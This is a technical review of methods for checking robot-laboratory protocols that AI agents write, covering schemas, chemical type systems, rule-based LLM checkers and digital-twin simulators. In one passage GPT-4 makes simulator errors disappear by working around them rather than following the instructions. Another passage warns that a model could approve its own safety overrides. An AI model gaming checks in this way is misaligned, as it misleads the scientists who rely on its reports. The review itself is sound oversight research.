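Without its memory, LabCompiler scores about the same as a general coding agent, but it uses a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 11 points lower by itself. Repeated checking explains part of the gain. In a separate test on 400 protocols, the full loop scored 47.0 and a single pass scored 40.9. Most of that improvement came from inconsistent steps and wrong values, where comparing parts of the text can reveal the error.

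The memory adds another 7 points. It also raises the repair score on the student protocols from 45.8 to 55.5, compared with 39.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. The improvement therefore carries over to natural errors, at least to errors that experts could sort into the benchmark's four fault categories. The student protocols are a useful test because none of them went into the memory, whose notes come from the same four kinds of planted fault as the benchmark. The 7-point gain alone could mean that LabCompiler had only learned what those faults look like.

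Recognising a fault is much easier than repairing it. With memory, LabCompiler correctly classified 94% of the missing-step faults, but its repairs scored only 44. For vague instructions such as "an appropriate amount", the right answer may not be in the text. LabCompiler's policy is then to ask, which is often the best response, but an unresolved fault earns no points. The scores therefore probably understate how useful the system is when a scientist is available to answer.

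The system may change protocols that were already correct. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, because every protocol in both sets contains an error.

### Two other designs

In their 2024 paper, Shi and colleagues represent a procedure as a protocol dependence graph, which records the order of the operations and the movement of materials between them. Their translator first matches each sentence to an operation in a formal language. It then tracks materials with a method from compilers, the programs that translate source code for computers. For each operation, it removes the materials consumed from a list and adds the ones produced. If a step needs a filtrate and no earlier step filtered anything, the filtrate will be missing from the list. Finally, the translator simulates the sequence to find implicit requirements, such as the capacity of the flask.

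The translator's output scored above 85% on average against expert translations of 75 experiments with 1,166 steps. The scores were ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much wording two texts share. These are poor measures for a protocol, because writing 4 °C instead of 37 °C changes one item in a long text and hardly affects the score. Shi and colleagues also found that their translator relied mostly on a single sentence or its neighbours, while the experts considered the whole experiment. Reading locally works for most operations, since about 90% use something that the previous step produced, but it fails on the remaining connections between distant steps.

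*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the translation between two language models and a rule-based engine. The first model, the parser, rewrites the prose as a structured list and separates the steps for people from the steps for machines. The engine then produces the final commands. The second model compares the original text, the list and the commands, and can return corrections to the parser, which has up to three attempts in total. In one example, the first attempt had the wrong incubation time, the wrong number of washes and no stop solution, and the second passed.

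They tested this on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test that uses antibodies to measure a substance in the wells of a plate. Accuracy is the share of parameters and commands that exactly match a reference made by experts, with a penalty for unnecessary steps. With GPT-5 as the parser, accuracy was 99.8% before any correction. GPT-4.1 reached 93%, and the very small GPT-4.1-nano only 7%.

The rule-based engine was faster and more accurate than GPT-5 was when it wrote the device commands directly. GPT-5's commands broke rules about pipette tips and coordinates, or put steps in the wrong order. Because the engine always applies its rules the same way, Choi and colleagues attribute nearly all the remaining errors to the parser.

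Their near-perfect result covers one family of experiments on one platform, so it isn't comparable with LabCompiler's lower scores, which cover many kinds of damaged protocols. Both designs use a language model to interpret the prose and fixed rules for as much of the conversion as possible. This makes the conversion reliable, but most errors occur in the interpretation, where a mistake can still produce a valid protocol.

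### When a valid protocol describes the wrong experiment

A formal protocol is faithful if it describes the experiment that the scientist intended. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested an agent that writes protocols for EOS, a system that coordinates laboratory equipment. In a simulated colour-mixing laboratory, 63 of the agent's 65 first attempts needed no correction. One of the two failed protocols mixed the colours without fetching a beaker first.

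A subtler problem occurred when they asked the agent to plan a campaign for optimising a crystallisation. The original laboratory's campaign optimised yield, purity and the rejection of impurities, but the agent's version optimised only yield. It also varied the shaking speed, which the original held constant. The prompt had specified neither point. The resulting campaign could run without errors and still recommend conditions that give a high yield of impure crystals.

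Later checks on the formal text can't catch every mistranslation. Suppose one chemist wants a two-fold dilution and another wants a three-fold dilution, but a translator gives both the same two-fold protocol $p$. Any validator that is given only the protocol and the laboratory state $s$ will return the same result $V(p, s)$ for both chemists, although only one has the right protocol. This is true even if the validator uses a language with formal semantics and proves properties of the protocol. To tell the two cases apart, the validator needs a second statement of what the chemist wanted.

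Some misreadings are caught anyway because they lead to something impossible, such as an overfull well. But when a model receives the error messages and tries again, it can get rid of the errors without following the instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control physical systems, describes an early setup in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a pipetting robot and received errors from the manufacturer's simulator for up to five rounds. For one longer protocol, GPT-4's final script ran without errors because it worked around the earlier ones instead of performing the operations in the instructions.

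General rules can fill in some of what the scientist intended but the written procedure leaves out. *AEGIS* checks protocols against rules such as using a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. Nearly every scientist doing that type of experiment wants this, but such a rule can't determine whether a particular scientist wanted a two-fold or a three-fold dilution.

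### Comparing the protocol with the original

The obvious way to check a formal protocol is to compare it with the original text. For LabCompiler's standard-action graphs, two language models compared 50 protocols with their sources and gave average scores of 96.4 for including the right operations, 96.2 for details and 94.6 for the relations between steps. The models marked each protocol from 0 to 5, where 4 means minor issues only, and the marks were converted to a scale of 100, so the averages are not the percentage of protocols without errors. The average for relations would be about 94.6 if one protocol in four had minor issues and the rest had none, which would leave an automated laboratory with a lot of protocols to correct.

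In a larger test on 100 protocols, the score falls to 53.8 for the final code that controls the devices. Much of the drop comes from steps for which LabCompiler produced no executable code, which count as zero. Only about 63% of the automated steps passed the device checks. If all the others scored zero, the steps that passed would average roughly 85, still clearly below the graphs' score.

Li and colleagues had experts mark 30% of the answers without seeing the models' marks, and the experts' and models' average marks differed by less than 2 points. This supports the overall scores but doesn't establish that the models find the error in any particular protocol, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average.

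Choi and colleagues tested that question more directly by trying three models as the checker. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick passed translations too readily, and their feedback produced almost no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found many more errors, and its feedback raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from about 40% to between 70% and 80%.

Even this checker let through poor translations. About 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's protocols eventually passed, but its average accuracy was only about 13%. If that average covers all 30 protocols, the ones that passed were at most about a third correct on average (0.13 / 0.4 ≈ 0.33). Even on a strict accuracy measure, that is low for protocols that had passed a comparison with the original. The checker's weakness matters less with GPT-5, because strong parsers need less correction, but it would matter on unfamiliar experiments, where a strong parser might also make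 mistakes.

Comparing steps can also miss problems that arise after them, such as errors in calculating the results. Choi and colleagues demonstrated their system by measuring protein in five batches of serum. The protocol passed on the first attempt and the robot carried it out. In the published data, every serum sample absorbed more light than the standard containing 10 µg/mL of protein, so its protein concentration should be higher. Yet the reported concentrations are between 2.2 and 4.5 µg/mL. A straight line fitted to the five published standards gives about 13 to 16 µg/mL. Unless the paper leaves out some correction, the calculation went wrong, even though the original text included the instruction to calculate the concentrations.

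### Translating back and asking people

Another option is to translate the formal protocol back into prose, ideally with a model that hasn't seen the original, and compare the two texts. This could expose some errors. A scientist who reads "move liquid from column 2 into column 1" will probably notice that the dilution runs backwards, which is easy to miss in a line of code. But back-translation can also hide errors. If the original says "room temperature" and the formal protocol says 20 °C, a back-translation that says "room temperature" will match the original, and the comparison won't show that the translator chose a specific temperature. None of the systems discussed here measures how often back-translation catches mistakes.

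EOS shows the protocol as a diagram, which updates as the agent works and which the scientist can edit directly. The agent must get the scientist's approval before it changes anything or starts a run. Angelopoulos and colleagues haven't tested how many errors people find this way.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people miss quite a few faults. People correctly answered 79% of 108 multiple-choice questions about protocol faults in the LAB-Bench benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% and LabCompiler 86%. Finding a fault without a list of options is presumably harder. The test set for *AEGIS* included 11 supposedly correct protocols, mostly unchanged from Opentrons' official tutorials and protocol library, but two of them turned out to have a real bug in how they reused pipette tips.

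Asking the scientist before writing the protocol may be more effective. When the EOS agent had a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the crystallisation prompt didn't specify what to optimise, and asked. But asking only helps with gaps that the agent recognises. The main source of errors in those tests was the agent making assumptions, such as that a balance didn't need zeroing, instead of asking.

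A scientist could also state the expected outcome in a form that software can check. For the serial dilution, a single line would state that column $k$ should end up with dye at $1/2^k$ of its original strength. A program that tracks the liquids could then reject both the reversed dilution and a three-fold dilution. The line has to come from the scientist, or at least from a separate reading of the request. If the model that misread the request also writes the expected outcome, that outcome will match the incorrect protocol and the check will pass.

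## Checks that read the protocol

Most checks compare the protocol with something people prepared earlier: a list of permitted fields, a table of dangerous mixtures, a set of rules for one kind of experiment, or equations for the chemistry. For these checks, the scientist doesn't have to state an expected outcome.

### Fields, units and ranges

A schema lists the fields that a record must have and the values that each field may take. A schema for one step on a pipetting robot could have five lines:

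```
operation:    "transfer" or "mix"
source:       a plate or reservoir, and a position on it
destination:  a plate, and a well from A1 to H12
volume_uL:    a number from 1 to 200
new_tip:      "always" or "never"
```

Software can check a protocol against a schema almost instantly. It rejects a step with no volume, a volume of "an appropriate amount", a volume of 500 with no unit, and a transfer to well J3 on a plate whose rows run from A to H. These checks are fast enough to run on every protocol. GPT-5's designs for Ginkgo also had to satisfy a schema.

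A required field doesn't guarantee a carefully chosen value, though. After the schema rejects "an appropriate amount", the model may guess 50, and the schema can't detect that it was a guess. The schema also catches only some unit errors. If the model writes 0.1 for 0.1 mL, the schema rejects it because the minimum is 1 µL. But if the model writes 2 for 2 mL, the schema accepts it without warning as 2 µL, a thousandth of the intended volume.

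A harmful plan can also satisfy every line of the schema. Suppose the first step moves 100 µL from reservoir compartment 1 to well B4, and the second adds 100 µL from compartment 2. If the compartments hold bleach and ammonia, the well gives off toxic gas. Repeating the two steps for the whole plate uses nearly 10 mL of each liquid. Adding a field for the liquid's name wouldn't fix this, since a laboratory may have good reasons to allow both liquids, and the schema applies to one step at a time, so it can't rule out the combination.

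A schema can also cover a whole series of steps, as *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes for scientific computing. In its example, the steps are to load a dataset, train a model on some of its columns, and use that model to design a material. Each step can be valid on its own even if the dataset lacks the columns needed to train the model. The check therefore tests whether each step's output fits the next step's input, whether every parameter has a value, and whether the steps can be put in a workable order. Shi and colleagues' translator does the equivalent for laboratory work by tracking materials from step to step.

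Strickland and colleagues call a system "schema-gated" if nothing can run without passing the schema, and "schema-described" if the schema covers the tools but the model can also act in other ways. If an agent can log in to the robot's computer and send commands directly, the system is schema-described, however good the schema is.

The proposal is untested, and Strickland and colleagues call a trial of a working system their most pressing next step. Their evidence so far comes from interviews with 18 industrial experts and a review in which language models scored 20 existing systems. They accept that a schema can't judge whether an analysis is scientifically appropriate. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) similarly distinguishes structural validity, which a schema can enforce, from scientific validity, which depends on evidence and knowledge of the field.

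### Types for chemicals

Programming languages use types to stop a program from, say, multiplying a number by a name. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to chemicals. BioScript is a language for laboratories-on-a-chip, small devices that move droplets over a grid of electrodes.

The types come from two US government agencies, which sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups. A chemical's type is the set of groups it belongs to. A table gives a result for every pair of groups. Software fills in each cell by considering every pair of chemicals from the two groups. If the agencies class any of these pairs as "Incompatible", the software blocks the whole cell. Otherwise, the cell lists the groups of any products, plus the two original groups, because some of each ingredient usually remains in the mixture.

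When a program mixes a liquid with groups $A$ and a liquid with groups $B$, the checker looks up every pair:

$$\text{type of mixture} \supseteq \bigcup_{a \in A,\; b \in B} \text{table}(a, b).$$

If any of these cells is blocked, the program has no valid type and doesn't run.

Ott and colleagues give two programs based on published routes to the painkiller acetaminophen. The first mixes hydroxylamine hydrochloride with toluene and heats the mixture at 105 °C for 24 hours. The checker accepts this program because no pairing of the two chemicals' groups is blocked.

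The second program has four steps:

1. Mix acetic acid with tetrahydrofuran, a solvent.
2. Add water.
3. Add acetonitrile, another solvent.
4. Keep the mixture at 20 °C for 12 hours.

After step 2, the mixture's type includes the groups of the acid, the solvent and water. In step 3, the checker compares each of these groups with those of acetonitrile. The cell for water is blocked because the table lists hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas, as a possible product. The program therefore fails, even though water and acetonitrile never appear in the same instruction and the five-line schema could not have connected them.

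This refusal is almost certainly a mistake, because chemists routinely mix water with acetonitrile as a solvent for liquid chromatography. Some related compounds do release hydrogen cyanide in water, but the table only distinguishes groups of chemicals, and one hazardous pair is enough to block a whole cell. With 9,800 chemicals in 68 groups, the average group has at least 144 members, so a typical cell covers about 20,000 pairs.

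Long protocols are more likely to be wrongly refused, because they require more look-ups and each one can cause a wrong refusal. In the tests, a material belonged to about three groups on average, so mixing two materials requires about nine look-ups. The mixture can then belong to six or more groups, in which case adding a third material takes 18 or more look-ups.

BioScript rejected all five test programs based on documented accidents, such as mixing nitric acid with methanol, and accepted 14 procedures known to be safe. The solvent example isn't among the 14, and the set is too small to show how often BioScript would wrongly reject a working chemist's procedure.

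The type system also prevents a program from using the same material twice. Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2021), in a shorter paper with the same title, give the example `x = mat; y = x; z = x`. This would be harmless if the variables held numbers, but with liquids the second instruction moves the whole sample to `y`, leaving nothing for `z`, so the checker rejects the program. A scientist who needs the sample twice has to split it first. But the types don't include volumes, so the checker can accept a program that splits a tiny droplet into more parts than the chip could handle.

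### What the BioScript proof assumes

In the mathematical model of BioScript, a program that reaches an unsafe mixture or a missing sample gets stuck, because no rule describes a next step. Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes the type check either has finished or can take a next step, and that what remains after that step also passes the check. By repetition, such a program never gets stuck.

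The proof covers branches and loops without listing every path. After an if-statement, for example, a sample counts as available only if both branches leave it available. The checker has to examine each branch only once, however many paths the branches create.

The proof takes the hazard table as given. For any chemical $c$ in group $a$ and any chemical $d$ in group $b$, it assumes the following:

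- If mixing $c$ with $d$ is unsafe, then the cell for $a$ and $b$ is blocked.
- If mixing them is safe, then the product belongs to one of the groups in that cell.

An unknown reaction, a chemical in the wrong group or a mislabelled bottle can make the conclusion false even if the proof is valid. The table also omits reaction conditions. If the accepted program heated its mixture to 205 °C, far above toluene's boiling point of 111 °C, it would still pass the type check. Ott and colleagues suggest adding temperature, acidity, volume and concentration to the types, but they note that the available datasets lack information on how reactions depend on these.

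### Rules about the experiment

Moving a pipette tip from a DNA sample into a control well creates no chemical hazard, but it can ruin the experiment. The first layer of *AEGIS* looks for errors like this in Python protocols before the run. *AEGIS* also has a camera monitor.

It has 22 rules for five kinds of experiment, including serial dilution, DNA copying and protein measurement. Each rule has a statement in English, a severity and a scope, and some have hints about what to look for in the code. One rule requires mixing after every dilution step. Another requires the robot to dispense protein standards from the lowest concentration to the highest, so that liquid left in the tip affects the next standard less.

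A language model applies the rules. It receives all 22 rules, a guide to the robot's commands, and the protocol. It returns the type of experiment, any violations with the wells involved, and a verdict.

Ordinary software could search the code for suspicious patterns instead, but some violations don't appear in any single line. For example, the robot's transfer command has a setting that controls when it takes a new tip. If the author leaves it out, the default can use one tip for a series of wells, even though no line of code specifies reuse. In the tests, fixed patterns missed five faulty protocols, and detecting four of these required reasoning about how the code runs.

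The main test used 24 protocols, 13 with one planted fault each and 11 that were supposedly correct. All five language models found all 13 planted faults. Two of the 11, both official protocols for serial dilution, had the tip-reuse bug mentioned earlier. The adjusted scores count these two as faulty, which gives 15 faulty protocols and nine correct ones.

The score is $F_1$, which combines missed faults and false alarms:

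$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{faults found}}{2 \times \text{faults found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{faults missed}}.$$

The best models found all 15 faults with one false alarm, so they scored 30/31, or 0.97. With the original labels, the same verdicts would score 26/29, or 0.90.

The models' scores with the rules, and with the same prompt minus the rules, were:

| Model | False alarms with rules | $F_1$ with rules | False alarms without rules | $F_1$ without rules |
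| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.79 |

The fixed patterns scored 0.74 without a model.

The rules mainly stop the models from flagging things that don't matter. Without them, GPT-4o flagged 10 of the 11 official protocols, which would make it useless as a validator. The choice of model mattered less. Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download, matched the best of the others. It took about 57 seconds per protocol, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, but that is a small delay before a run of several hours. All five models are old by late 2026, so current ones might do better.

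*AEGIS* concludes that its first layer "never misses a real bug". The layer found all 15 faults in the test set, but this is weak evidence about rare misses. A checker that missed 18% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result ($0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$). The scores without rules also suggest that models can miss faults. For o4-mini, a score of 0.80 with six false alarms is possible only if it missed one of the 15 faults, presumably in a tutorial.

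The test also includes only faults that existing rules were written to catch. Each planted fault breaks one rule, so the 13 faults test at most 13 of the 22 rules. *AEGIS* describes the test as measuring rule coverage, not the detection of unforeseen errors.

### Fixed programs and language models as checkers

The AEGIS checker uses a language model to detect violations and has a measured error rate. A "pass" means that the model found no violation, but it doesn't prove that there is none, even for the 22 written rules. BioScript's proof, by contrast, applies to every program that passes its type check.

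Some fixed programs have not been proven correct. A schema checker can have a bug, and the fixed patterns in AEGIS did worse than any of the models. But a deterministic checker returns the same result for the same file every time, so an engineer can reproduce a mistake, find its cause and correct it.

Rejections are easier to trust than acceptances. *A Framework for Automated Correctness Checking of Biochemical Protocol Realizations* (2022) describes a checker for droplet chips. It compares the intended operations with the electrode commands that design software produced, and returns "yes" or "no". A "no" comes with a counterexample that shows a possible cause, which an engineer can inspect without trusting the checker. A language model that names a rule and the offending wells helps in much the same way, but when it accepts a protocol, there is nothing comparable to inspect.

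Another difference is that a language model can give different verdicts on the same file, so a faulty protocol may pass on a later attempt. If a checker missed a fault 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, a faulty file submitted 20 times would have a 64% chance of being accepted at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but a laboratory should still store the first verdict and refuse to check an unchanged file again.

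Names and comments can also mislead a language model. The models in *AEGIS* used them to identify the kind of experiment, but the proposer may have written the comments. If the proposer labels the DNA-free control "sample 8", a checker may not apply the rule about controls. BioScript ignores comments, but it still depends on the program naming each chemical correctly.

### Equations for the chemistry

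The strongest approach here is to define mathematically what every instruction does to the liquids, which computer scientists call a formal semantics. Abate, Cardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics*, describe a sample by the concentrations $x$ of its chemicals, its volume $V$ and its temperature $T$. Mixing two samples adds their volumes and averages the rest. If $w$ is the first sample's share of the total volume, the mixture has

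$$x = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad T = w\,T_1 + (1-w)\,T_2.$$

Dispensing a fraction $p$ of a sample divides it into volumes $pV$ and $(1-p)V$ with the same concentrations. During a wait, the chemicals react according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sum_{\tau} v_\tau \, k_\tau(T) \prod_{S} x_S^{\,r_{S,\tau}}.$$

For each reaction $\tau$, $v_\tau$ is the net change in the number of molecules of each chemical, $k_\tau$ is the rate constant, and $r_{S,\tau}$ is the number of molecules of chemical $S$ that go into the reaction. Given a protocol, the equations together predict what the final sample contains.

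One of their examples mixes an acid with a base. It starts with 1 mL of hydrochloric acid and 1 mL of sodium hydroxide, both at 0.1 M (moles per litre). The protocol takes a fraction $p_1$ of the acid and a fraction $p_2$ of the base, mixes them and waits.

With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, the mixture has a volume of 0.9 mL. Before any reaction, it contains $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.056$ M of acid and 0.044 M of base. Neutralisation leaves 0.011 M of acid, which gives a pH of about 1.95. A specification that requires a pH between 1.9 and 2.0 would accept this protocol and reject one with the two fractions swapped, while a schema would treat both protocols the same.

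Small pipetting errors can change the pH a lot. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, the acid and base cancel exactly, and the pH is 7. If the robot dispenses 1% (5 µL) too much acid, the pH falls to 3.3. Abate and colleagues therefore provide a second version of the equations, in which dispensed volumes and waiting times vary at random. The check then calculates how likely the result is to fall in the required range.

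They applied this version to a DNA logic gate, a mixture of DNA strands that should release an output strand only if two input strands are present. The final output concentration must fall within a narrow range. They simulated 20,000 runs for each combination of two dispensing fractions and found that about 0.5 and 0.54 were among the best settings. This result is an estimate within a model rather than a proof, and random sampling error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.7 percentage points.

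This language also requires the protocol to use each sample exactly once. The printed DNA protocol breaks that rule by dispensing the first input twice and never using the second, probably because of a typing error. Readers could easily overlook this, but a simple program enforcing the rule would reject the protocol.

### How the equations can be wrong

This kind of check works only if someone has written down the right chemistry. Abate and colleagues give a rate constant of $2.81 \times 10^{-10}$ for the acid and base. If concentrations are in moles per litre, as the rest of the example suggests, neutralisation would take hundreds of thousands of years, but in reality it is practically instant. The constant was presumably meant for other units, but software would use it as written and predict that the mixture stays strongly acidic.

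The treatment of random variation can also be unrealistic. In the second version, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which is mathematically convenient. But almost 10% of waits then last less than a tenth of the intended time, and a robot's clock is far more accurate than that.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti (2021), in *A Language for Modeling And Optimizing Experimental Biological Protocols*, extended the approach to calculate both an average and a variance for each concentration. In one example with three substances, b turns a into more b, and c turns b into more c. The amount of b therefore rises and then falls, and the protocol should stop at the peak. Combining the equations with six measurements gave a waiting time of about 230 seconds. The method can help design a protocol as well as check one.

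In this version, the variance comes from the random motion of molecules, and pipetting is exact. The equations also treat the two halves of a divided sample as statistically independent. For two samples with variances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, where $w$ is again the first sample's share of the volume, the mixture has variance

$$w^2\,\Sigma_1 + (1-w)^2\,\Sigma_2.$$

If a protocol divides a sample into equal halves and pours them back together, this formula halves the variance, although nothing useful has happened. Cardelli and colleagues acknowledge the effect and accept it to keep the calculations simple. A planner optimizing for low predicted variance could add pointless splitting and mixing steps.

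### Strength, coverage and wrong refusals

Checks that can establish more apply to fewer experiments. A schema works for nearly any procedure, while BioScript works for chemicals in its table. The AEGIS rules cover five kinds of experiment. The equations require knowing the relevant reactions and their rates, which are often what an experiment is meant to find out. The equations are therefore most useful when the chemistry is familiar and the protocol is new.

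Stricter checks can also refuse valid experiments. BioScript, for example, rejects water with acetonitrile. In *AEGIS*, Claude Opus 4's only false alarm after the relabelling was on a protocol that picked up and dropped a tip for every transfer, which was a correct but unusual way to write the code. That is one false alarm among nine correct protocols, or 11%, although nine is too few for a precise estimate. Combining checks increases the share of valid protocols refused. If two checks each refuse 10% independently, together they refuse 19%.

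Schemas reject valid work when they have no entry for a new operation. Strickland and colleagues expect this most often in frontier research, where flexibility matters most. They suggest that a language model could draft the missing entry, which would then go through the same automated checks as one written by a person.

A check may correctly detect a hazard but reject a step that the experiment needs. Mixing bleach with ammonia is normally an accident, but a chemist may deliberately make a toxic gas to use in the next step. BioScript therefore lets the programmer override the type check. In a laboratory where a language model writes the programs, a person should control the override, since otherwise the model could approve its own exceptions.

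Wrongly rejecting protocols can also distort the results of a campaign. Suppose a model is looking for the best solvent mixture, and the validator wrongly rejects every combination of water and acetonitrile. The model will probably move on to other solvents, and the campaign will end with the best of those. Each run may be safe and each measurement correct, but the conclusion is wrong if one of the rejected mixtures would have performed better. The laboratory can detect this only if it keeps a record of the rejected protocols and someone reviews it alongside the results.

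## Checks that simulate the protocol

Whether a robot can take 100 µL from well C3 depends on what the well contains at that point. The text of the protocol doesn't show this, or whether a lid has been left on the plate or the tip rack is empty.

A validator can handle this by simulation, which means copying the current laboratory state and carrying out the protocol on the copy. The true state before run $t$ is $s_t$, but the software only has a record of it, $\hat{s}_t$. The simulation starts from $x_0 = \hat{s}_t$ and applies each command $u_k$ in turn:

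$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k),$$

where $f$ is the simulator's rule for what a command does. For a transfer of 100 µL, $f$ subtracts 100 µL from the source and adds it to the destination. If C3 holds 150 µL, one transfer leaves 50 µL and a second would leave −50 µL, so the validator rejects a protocol that makes both.

A simulation can mislead if the record $\hat{s}_t$ is wrong, or if $f$ leaves out something that happens in the real laboratory. It also uses made-up instrument readings, so one simulation of a branching protocol tests only one path.

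### VERID's virtual run

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes VERID, a system Google researchers built around a pipetting robot, a plate reader and a robotic arm. Its digital twin stores the position, shape, condition and contents of every item on the robot's deck, including the volume and height of the liquid in each well. It also stores how items relate, such as which plate a lid covers. The twin runs on a server and keeps its record from one program to the next. Ordinary laboratory scripts can also count liquids and tips, but they lose the count when they end.

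The agent writes a separate program, or "command block", for each stage of an experiment, such as a dilution series. A command block is the formal protocol for one run, and it goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the twin what is on the deck, for example how much liquid well C3 contains, and writes the block.
2. The controller copies the twin's current state and executes the block on the copy, fast-forwarding through incubations and other waits.
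3. If the virtual run breaks a rule, VERID keeps the block away from the hardware, and the agent can revise it.
4. If the block passes, the agent can send it to the machines, which triggers another check against the live twin.
5. Information from the hardware updates the twin during the run. The next block starts from the updated state.

The simulator tracks liquid volumes, pipette tips, deck geometry and elapsed time, so it can reject a block that overfills a well, draws air from an empty one, runs out of tips, or dispenses into a plate with its lid on. VERID also has rules about which chemicals are compatible. Its designers drew on *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, and wrote such limits as conditions that software can check.

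The researchers tested VERID in three case studies with food dyes in water, which are cheap and easy to measure. The agent was a preview version of Google's Gemini 4.

### A move that did not fit

In the second case study, the agent had to bring four dye stocks, each in its own compartment of a trough, to specified absorbances. A compartment holds 15.7 mL and the plan called for 12 mL of liquid, so adding water could dilute the dye by a factor of at most about 1.3. The strength of the stocks was more uncertain than that, so the agent decided to measure them first instead of simply adding water until the colour was right.

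The agent then tried to lower all eight of the robot's pipetting channels into one compartment. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent changed the plan to mix with seven channels and sample with four at a time. Without the simulator, the robot might have driven the outer tips into the wall.

The rejection may also have been unnecessary. The simulator's figures, 72.0 mm for eight tips and 63.0 mm for seven, allow 9 mm per tip, the standard distance between neighbouring wells on a 96-well plate. At that spacing, the centres of the two outermost of eight tips are 63 mm apart, so all eight would fit if each was less than 8.2 mm wide where it entered the trough. Manufacturers commonly make 12-column troughs like this one for eight-channel pipettes. The workaround caused little trouble here, but a strict geometric rule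 can block a workable move, just as a strict chemical rule can.

### Errors that passed

The serial dilution in the first case study passed the virtual run but still went wrong. Each step should have halved the concentration, but the measured dilution factor was about 1.4 to 1.5 for the red, green and yellow dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for blue.

The absorbance data led the agent to suspect poor mixing. The operator reviewed the video and found that, with the tips at the floor of the well, dense dye stayed in a layer at the bottom. Each transfer therefore picked up about 68–70% of the dye instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed flat against the floor, which partly blocked them and made the replicates inconsistent.

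The layering explains the low factor. If each transfer carries a fraction $q$ of a well's dye to the next well, neighbouring wells differ by a factor of $1/q$, which is 2 for $q = 0.5$ but only 1.43 for $q = 0.7$. Over 11 steps, a factor of 1.45 dilutes the dye about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold, which would leave the last well about 34 times too concentrated.

The simulator raised no error because a 100 µL transfer from a layered well has the right volume. The revised protocol raised the tips and mixed each column four times, drawing liquid from near the bottom and releasing it near the surface. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. Because small errors compound, a factor of 1.92 at every step would still leave the last well more than 50% too concentrated.

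The second case study had a less obvious error. After the run, channel 8's readings were 28% to 47% lower than the other channels' for all four dyes, so the channel looked faulty. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a diagnostic experiment. With dry tips, all eight channels delivered almost the same amount. When channels 2 to 8 mixed the liquid in the trough and channel 1 stayed dry, the low reading moved to channel 1.

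Channel 8 had been correct, and the other seven were too high. Mixing in the trough had left a film of concentrated dye inside their tips, which washed off in the wells and added about 4.9 µL (41%) to the intended 12 µL. The same film would add only 20% to a 24 µL dose, and this difference accounts for a 14.5% mismatch between the two dilution levels.

The simulator's rejection of the eight-channel move helped to expose this error. If all eight tips had mixed the dye, all eight would have carried the film, and no channel would have stood out. The main remaining clue would have been the mismatch between dilution levels.

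A simulator can only check the physics it models. VERID's simulator did not model layers of dye or films inside tips, so it could not detect the errors they caused. Repeating the experiment would not have helped either, because both errors recur every time.

### Learning what the simulator leaves out

The third case study tested whether an agent could discover such effects without help. An automated system prepared four mixtures of two dyes each. The agent had to work out their composition with one 96-well plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead camera. The score measures how far the agent's estimates are from the truth, and zero is perfect. (It is mostly a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, in thousandths of a nat.)

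In the first challenge, an agent that could look at its results and run further experiments scored 85, while one that had to commit to a single plan scored 205.

More runs didn't always help. In the next challenge, an agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four cycles. It had added small amounts of concentrated dye, which saturated the camera's red channel and were hard for the robot to dispense accurately. The agent diagnosed both problems from its own data and recorded limits for its successor, which scored 58 on a new set of mixtures.

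This is limited evidence that the notes caused the improvement, because each score comes from a single agent and some pairs of dyes are much harder to tell apart than others. The new set was probably not much easier, though, since the single-plan agents scored 142 on the earlier set and 162 on the new one.

The agents store what they learn as notes and analytical models for later agents. These can improve the next proposal but don't change the check. If a note gives a minimum volume for accurate transfers and a later agent ignores it, the block can still pass the virtual run unless someone adds the limit to the simulator.

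### Simulating the robots instead of the liquids

*PRISM*, from Argonne National Laboratory, simulates a different part of the laboratory, its instruments. The researchers took manufacturers' computer models of a pipetting robot, a plate-carrying arm and other instruments, added solid surfaces and moving joints, and arranged the models to match the real room. The laboratory's usual control software then sends its commands to the simulated machines.

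The simulation stops if objects collide unexpectedly, if the arm reaches for a missing plate, or if a position is out of reach. The language model then receives an English description of the error and revises the protocol.

Six models from 2025 each wrote a protocol for copying DNA. Five left out the steps for opening the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and the plate reader before inserting a plate. GPT-5 made no mistakes, and the other five models needed two or three attempts to pass the simulation. The stronger models fixed every instance of an error after one error message, while others fixed only the instance in the message and then failed at the next one.

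The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passed the simulation with a protocol that had no step for peeling the seal off the plate. The plate reader can't measure correctly through the seal, but the simulator only checked that the plate could move from one machine to the next. A researcher had to point out the missing step.

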